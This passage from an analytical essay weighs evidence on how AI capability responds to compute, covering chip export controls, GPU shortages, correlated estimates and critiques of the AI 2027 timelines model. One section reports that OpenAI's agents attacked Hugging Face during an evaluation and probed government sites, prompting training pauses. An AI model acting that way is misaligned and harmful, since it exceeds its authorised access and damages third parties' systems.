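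Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion partly because they test whether the feedback is strong enough now, whereas Tadepalli tests whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent rates of improvement continued. The feedback could therefore be too weak today and still pass the threshold later.

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. If large experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, progress could slow even if AI passes both of Tadepalli's tests.

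## What the cases share and where they differ

Forecasters still have no clean measurement of how algorithmic progress responds to compute, though they have better evidence on what compute adds when methods stay the same. The table compares the eight cases by how well researchers know the size of the change in inputs, whether that change varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and what response they could observe.

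| Case | Push | Separate measure of its size | Independent variation | Response | Relevance to future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Greenhouse gases, aerosols, ice sheets | Good, except for aerosols | Partial | Surface temperature | Method only |
| Chess, Go and weather forecasting | Computing power | Good | Yes in tests of a single program, no in the long record | Playing strength, forecast error | General pattern, not the rate |
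| Technology costs and wartime production | Total output | Good, except for output before the war | Partial in wartime, little in peacetime | Cost or labour per unit | Low, because cost is not capability |
| Human brains | Brain size | Good | No | Human abilities, with no agreed scale | Loose limits only |
| Scaling experiments | Training compute | Good | Yes | Prediction error, test scores | High while methods and data stay the same |
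| Record of language models | Training compute, better methods | Fair for compute, poor for methods | Only within model families | Capability score | A ceiling on the direct response |
| Time horizons | Training and research compute | Fair | Only within model families | Length of tasks | High for similar tasks |
| AI research feedback | Staff, AI labour and compute | Poor | No | Algorithmic efficiency | High, but with the weakest data |

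The cleanest measurements come from narrow settings, such as one chess program run at several speeds or one family of language models, and they all concern the direct response. The evidence for the total response comes mostly from records in which compute and staff grew while methods improved.

### Three requirements for a known forcing

A past push can help bound a future response if researchers can measure the push's size separately from the response, the push doesn't depend on the response, and the system will react to the next push in much the same way.

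Carbon dioxide meets the requirement of a measured size very well, aerosols meet it badly, and compute falls in between. Compute can be counted in FLOP, but developers often keep the figures secret, so outsiders have to guess from spending, chip types and training time.

Independence matters more in AI than in climate science. Ice sheets were partly a response to temperature, but climate scientists can still use them because physics gives the size of their effect. No comparable law gives the effect of compute on capability, so researchers have to estimate it from records in which both rose. To do that, they need cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to capability.

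The requirement of a similar response is the easiest to overlook. American production in the Second World War came fairly close to meeting the other two requirements, but savings on fixed designs are a poor guide to systems that can do new things. The response can change even within one field. Stockfish 8 gained about nine times as much from a tenfold increase in compute at slow speeds as at fast ones.

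### Why technological trends usually fail the test

Companies buy compute because they expect it to raise capability, and good results attract money for more compute. To see how far this can mislead, suppose that 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, and that investors pay for 1% more compute whenever capability rises by 1%.

If a new chip factory adds 1% to the supply of compute, capability rises by 0.5%. Investors respond, and compute ends up 2% higher and capability 1% higher. Dividing the rise in capability by the rise in compute gives the correct elasticity, 0.5. If researchers instead invent a method that raises capability by 1%, investors respond, and both compute and capability end up 2% higher. The same division then gives an elasticity of 1, twice the true value. A record that mixes inventions with new factories will give a figure between 0.5 and 1, and nobody can tell where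 in that range without knowing what caused each rise.

Added money also pays for researchers and data, so methods improve while compute grows. In their analysis of economic feedback, Cunningham and colleagues list five more elasticities to estimate: the effect of AI capabilities on economic output, the effects of training compute and of data on capabilities, and the effects of experimental compute and of inference compute on algorithmic progress. One period of steady growth isn't enough to estimate all five.

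The history of AI has also happened only once. Researchers who study technology costs can compare dozens of products, and climate scientists can compare an ice age with a warm period. AI companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and raise money in the same boom, so adding more companies to a dataset adds less information than it seems to. Whitfill and Wu's study of how easily staff can replace compute covers four companies, but it has only two years of data from DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer in the group. They acknowledge that causation running in both directions may bias their results.

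Comparing researchers who have different amounts of compute at the same time avoids some of these problems but introduces another, because well-equipped groups may also have more staff or better-known authors. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2025. Papers that reported more graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, tended to receive somewhat more citations, but the number of processors explained little of the variation in citations. Many papers didn't report their hardware, and citations are a poor measure of what a system can do.

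### Chip export controls

A natural experiment could avoid these problems. The most obvious candidate is the export controls on advanced AI chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese developers did not choose to have fewer chips, which makes the controls more useful than an ordinary change in spending. The controls are still not fully independent of AI progress, because their purpose was to slow Chinese advances in AI.

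The size of the restriction is hard to establish. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines what the successive rules mean for exports of individual Nvidia processors and the performance gaps that could result. Its analysis covers the limit on each chip, but a developer's compute also depends on how many chips it has and whether it obeys the rules. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese AI companies were still obtaining controlled chips.

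Secrecy makes Chinese AI supercomputers harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners less willing to disclose their systems, particularly any that contain smuggled chips. It concludes that the effect on its own database is limited, because the number of Chinese systems added fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. That rise is only modest reassurance, since it can't show how many systems remain hidden.

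This uncertainty can greatly change the estimated effect of compute. If the controls left a Chinese developer 0.24 units behind where it would otherwise have been on Ho and colleagues' capability score, the implied effect would depend on how much compute the developer lost.

| Compute left under the controls | Implied gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.80 units |
| One quarter | 0.40 units |
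| One tenth | 0.24 units |

The record of language models already gives a range of about 0.23 to 0.90 units, so a test with this much uncertainty about the push would barely narrow it. Aerosols cause a similar difficulty in the warming record.

Chinese developers also changed their methods. *Whack-a-Chip* describes how companies, including the technology group Tencent, used better training software to build leading models on chips the rules still allowed. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier restrictions. If scarcity leads developers to find more efficient methods, they lose less capability than we would predict from the direct response alone.

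Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues looked for such adjustments around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024 in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks before and after each event. Weekly copies per project related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

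The comparison is weakly supported because Jin and colleagues inferred the region from the time of day. They assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the activity they counted as Chinese must include a lot from elsewhere. One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act, was also mainly an investment in American industry rather than a restriction on China.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on saving compute grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. However, they measured this by the difference between the two countries' numbers of contributions. If Chinese AI research of every kind was growing faster, that difference would rise even if Chinese researchers had not shifted their attention towards efficiency. Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and they did not measure how much the controls reduced capability.

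Even a precise measurement of export controls' effect on Chinese capabilities might not apply to a worldwide slowdown. Chinese developers can adopt methods and open models from countries with more compute, and Jin and colleagues found that they used American open models extensively. If every developer had less compute, there would be no better-supplied group to copy from. A global restriction could therefore have a much larger effect on capabilities than export controls of the same size.

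It is also unclear what would have happened without the controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that if the Chinese chip maker SMIC had been able to buy the best equipment, it would probably have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC, and Western firms would have invested less in response. If so, the controls also changed the supply of chips outside China, so developers elsewhere are not an unaffected comparison group.

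Economists have better methods for other outcomes. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares how finances changed at companies that became subject to controls and at companies that did not. Researchers could apply the same design to AI capability, but only a handful of companies train leading models, and all the Chinese ones face some version of the rules.

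### Shortages and rising prices

A compute shortage is a better test when its cause lies outside AI. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) studied a shortage caused by the cryptocurrency Pearl. After new mining software appeared, miners rented so many cheap graphics processors on the marketplace vast.ai that the share in use rose from about 57% to 94%.

The price of these cheap processors rose by 38%, while the price of processors for data centres, which Pearl's miners used much less, rose by 15%. The difference of about 23 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of mining, excluding the general growth in demand for AI. This estimate assumes that the two prices would otherwise have moved together. It is too low if some customers switched to data-centre processors and pushed up their price.

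The Pearl episode meets the independence requirement because miners wanted the coins and didn't care how well AI was doing. But it affected about 2,000 cheap machines, not the chips that leading developers use, and the study did not measure capability. Any effect on capability would have been hard to detect anyway. When the price rises 23%, a fixed budget buys 19% less compute. With the direct elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the time horizon would fall by about 9%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for recent models.

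Larger shortages have usually had causes that make them poor comparisons. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that the rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour in April 2026, a rise of 48% in 60 days. He says the shortage caused outages at Anthropic and led OpenAI to cancel products. The price rise seems to have come largely from demand for AI. When prices rise because AI is selling well, developers may be using more compute than ever, whereas a factory closure would raise prices and leave developers as a group with less compute than before. Price data alone can't distinguish the two cases.

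The cryptocurrency boom from the end of 2020 to the beginning of 2022 had a more independent cause. But *Will Surging Crypto Prices Damper Interest in AI?* (2024), a blog post, reports that internet searches for the main deep-learning programs fell sharply during the boom, and attributes this to people losing interest in AI as they turned to cryptocurrency. If the boom reduced both the compute available for AI and the number of people working on it, a researcher couldn't tell which caused any slowdown. Searches also mostly reflect newcomers and hobbyists, who don't train the leading models.

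A sudden increase in the use of compute could also serve as a test. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors did unexpectedly well in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and other researchers rushed to use the same hardware. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses this unexpected shift as a natural experiment to estimate how much the new importance of compute drew large organisations into AI research.

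That design is reasonable for studying participation. It would not work for studying the effect of compute on capability, because the surprise was itself a leap in capability. The leap helped cause the later increase in compute, and it made a new method popular at the same time.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company describes a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment and says it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had stopped training again.

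These pauses have exact dates, which is useful for a test, but two weeks is very short. Losing two weeks of progress would leave horizons about 10% shorter if they double every 89 days, and about 5% shorter if they double every seven months. A longer pause would be easier to detect, but a model's release date depends on safety reviews and business plans as well as training.

The pauses also fail the independence requirement, because OpenAI stopped training in response to what its models had done. During a pause in one kind of training, OpenAI still had the chips and could use them for other experiments or for customers, and its researchers could keep working on algorithms and safeguards. To measure the effect of compute from a pause, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI used the chips during that time.

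A more informative event would reduce the compute of some leading developers by a known amount for a year or more, for a reason unrelated to AI, and leave similar developers unaffected. Both groups would also have to disclose enough for outsiders to compare their systems on tests without a maximum score. No event so far has come close to meeting these conditions. Running the randomised trials inside AI companies that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be more practical than waiting for one that does.

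### Estimates that share their errors

Without a good natural experiment, forecasters have to combine imperfect estimates. Take two estimates of the elasticity of time horizons with respect to compute, 0.8 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error is roughly the typical size of the mistake. Since both are equally precise, the best combined estimate is their average, 0.65. Its standard error is

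0.3 × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

where r is the correlation between the two errors. If they are independent, r is zero and the combined standard error is 0.21. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 0.28, hardly better than a single estimate.

Adding more estimates does not solve the problem. The next table assumes that every estimate has a standard error of 0.3.

| Number of estimates | Combined error if independent | Combined error if correlated at 0.8 |
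|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the error cannot fall below 0.27, and even a hundred such estimates give less information than one and a half independent ones.

Estimates in AI are probably closer to the last column. Many take their training compute figures from Epoch AI and their time horizons from METR. Whitfill and Wu use Epoch AI's data for training compute and chip rental prices, while Tadepalli's model and the AI Futures Project's forecasts both use METR's record. The same few models, especially the Llama and GPT families, also recur across the estimates. If Epoch AI overestimates how fast compute has grown, every elasticity that researchers calculate by dividing by that growth will be too low, and averaging the elasticities won't reveal the error.

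This problem is milder for climate scientists, because measurements from satellites and from air bubbles in Antarctic ice share few sources of error.

Correlation between errors also changes how to interpret a gap between two estimates of the same quantity. If the errors are independent, the estimates will typically differ by about 0.42, so a gap of 0.3 is unremarkable. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the typical difference is only 0.19, and a gap of 0.3 suggests that the two methods may be measuring different things. That could be true here, since the values in the example are close to the 0.76 from growth rates for 2019 to 2025 and the 0.454 from model families. The growth-rate figure includes algorithmic progress and the model-family figure excludes it, so their average would not be a good estimate of either quantity.

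The estimates of 0.21 and 0.28 don't account for the chance that the model is wrong. Both might depend, for example, on horizons continuing to rise as a fixed power of compute. If returns level off instead, both would be wrong, however precisely researchers fitted them.

A forecaster can make a rough allowance for this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is right and the error of 0.28 applies. There is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and the true elasticity is then still centred on 0.65 but with a standard deviation of 0.8. The overall standard deviation is about 0.44, and the 20% chance of a wrong model contributes two-thirds of the variance. But the 20% and the 0.8 are judgements that can't be estimated from data within the model.

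### Whether such forecasts deserve numbers

Some critics think judgements of this kind should not be turned into numbers, at least when governments will act on them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about the probability that AI will cause human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

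Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a theory with which to convince a sceptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but we can't usefully estimate the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. There is no equivalent relation for technology or government. Some researchers have tried to calculate the compute that human-level AI would need from the computation in a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind these attempts far more tenuous than those about asteroids.

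That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. A good record does not show whose estimate of extinction risk is right, because it mostly reflects forecasts of ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts.

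These objections apply to some claims about the effect of compute more than to others. Researchers can measure how prediction error falls with compute, and they can test a forecast of next year's time horizons within a year, so they have both data and feedback. The objections are much stronger against estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI or the chance of a software-only singularity, because those estimates depend on events that have never happened and on analogies whose relevance is a matter of opinion.

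An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replies that people make claims about the future anyway. A critic who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, but readers can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a million. Numbers show how far two people disagree and how much each changes their mind after new evidence. The employee also cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecasters' combined probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion.

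One successful forecast doesn't show that forecasters are reliable, and accuracy on a question that resolves within months is weak evidence of accuracy on one about the end of the century. The cases here better support the argument that using numbers exposes disagreement. Cotra's Biological Anchors report gave an explicit rate for algorithmic progress, so later readers could compare it with data and find the main error. They couldn't have done this if she had written only that algorithms would improve "steadily".

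### The comparison with climate models

The same dispute arose over the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said that a concrete story gives other people something definite to dispute, but he accepted that detail makes a story less likely to be true. For example, the authors gave AI systems specific goals, though they put the probability of that particular outcome at perhaps 10 or 20%.

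He also said that the forecasts of timelines and later progress came late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained the authors' reasoning. This weakens the claim that the numbers constrained the scenario, though they did let readers inspect its assumptions.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025), is a useful and detailed examination of the model's code and reasoning.

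The forecasters cited shorter delays between finishing and releasing models as one argument for accelerating progress. According to titotal, shorter delays are instead a reason to expect slower growth than the chart suggests. If a company finishes two models 12 months apart but releases the first after 7 months and the second after 1, the releases are only 6 months apart, and progress looks twice as fast as it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

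The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms, according to their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

In an online discussion of the model, another critic objected to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. The critic compared it to climate researchers predicting that the effect of carbon would suddenly become far larger in 2028 because of something they thought might be happening on Jupiter. The forecasters had defended the assumption partly by suggesting that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, but the critic objected that language models are not people.

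Lifland replied that grounded quantitative models suit climate forecasting better, and that even there experts disagree about some parameters for qualitative reasons. He argued that forecasting AI matters and that nobody can include every important factor without some intuitive estimates, so publishing those estimates is better than offering a vague justification with no model.

Climate scientists also rely on judgement, but they can calculate most of the forcing from physics. In the *AI 2027* model, even the shape of the curve came from judgement. The critic objected to leaving the model's most influential assumption in an appendix without showing how changing it affected the results, not to publishing the model.

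The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought that an AI system would need a horizon of about 10 years to qualify as a superhuman programmer. At 2,000 working hours a year and without any speedup from AI research, the horizon would reach that length in about 73 months if the doubling time stayed constant, and in about 37 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave constant and shrinking doubling times a probability of roughly 40% each.

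Another participant questioned whether such probabilities should be so exact, arguing that forecasters who can find no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 should report the whole range from 40 to 50. An opponent answered that a range of medians is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number. Lifland agreed that nobody could determine the parameters precisely, but thought the model was still useful as a framework for discussion. Readers learn more about the forecast from seeing 37 and 73 months side by side, with the reason for each, than from seeing only a blended date.
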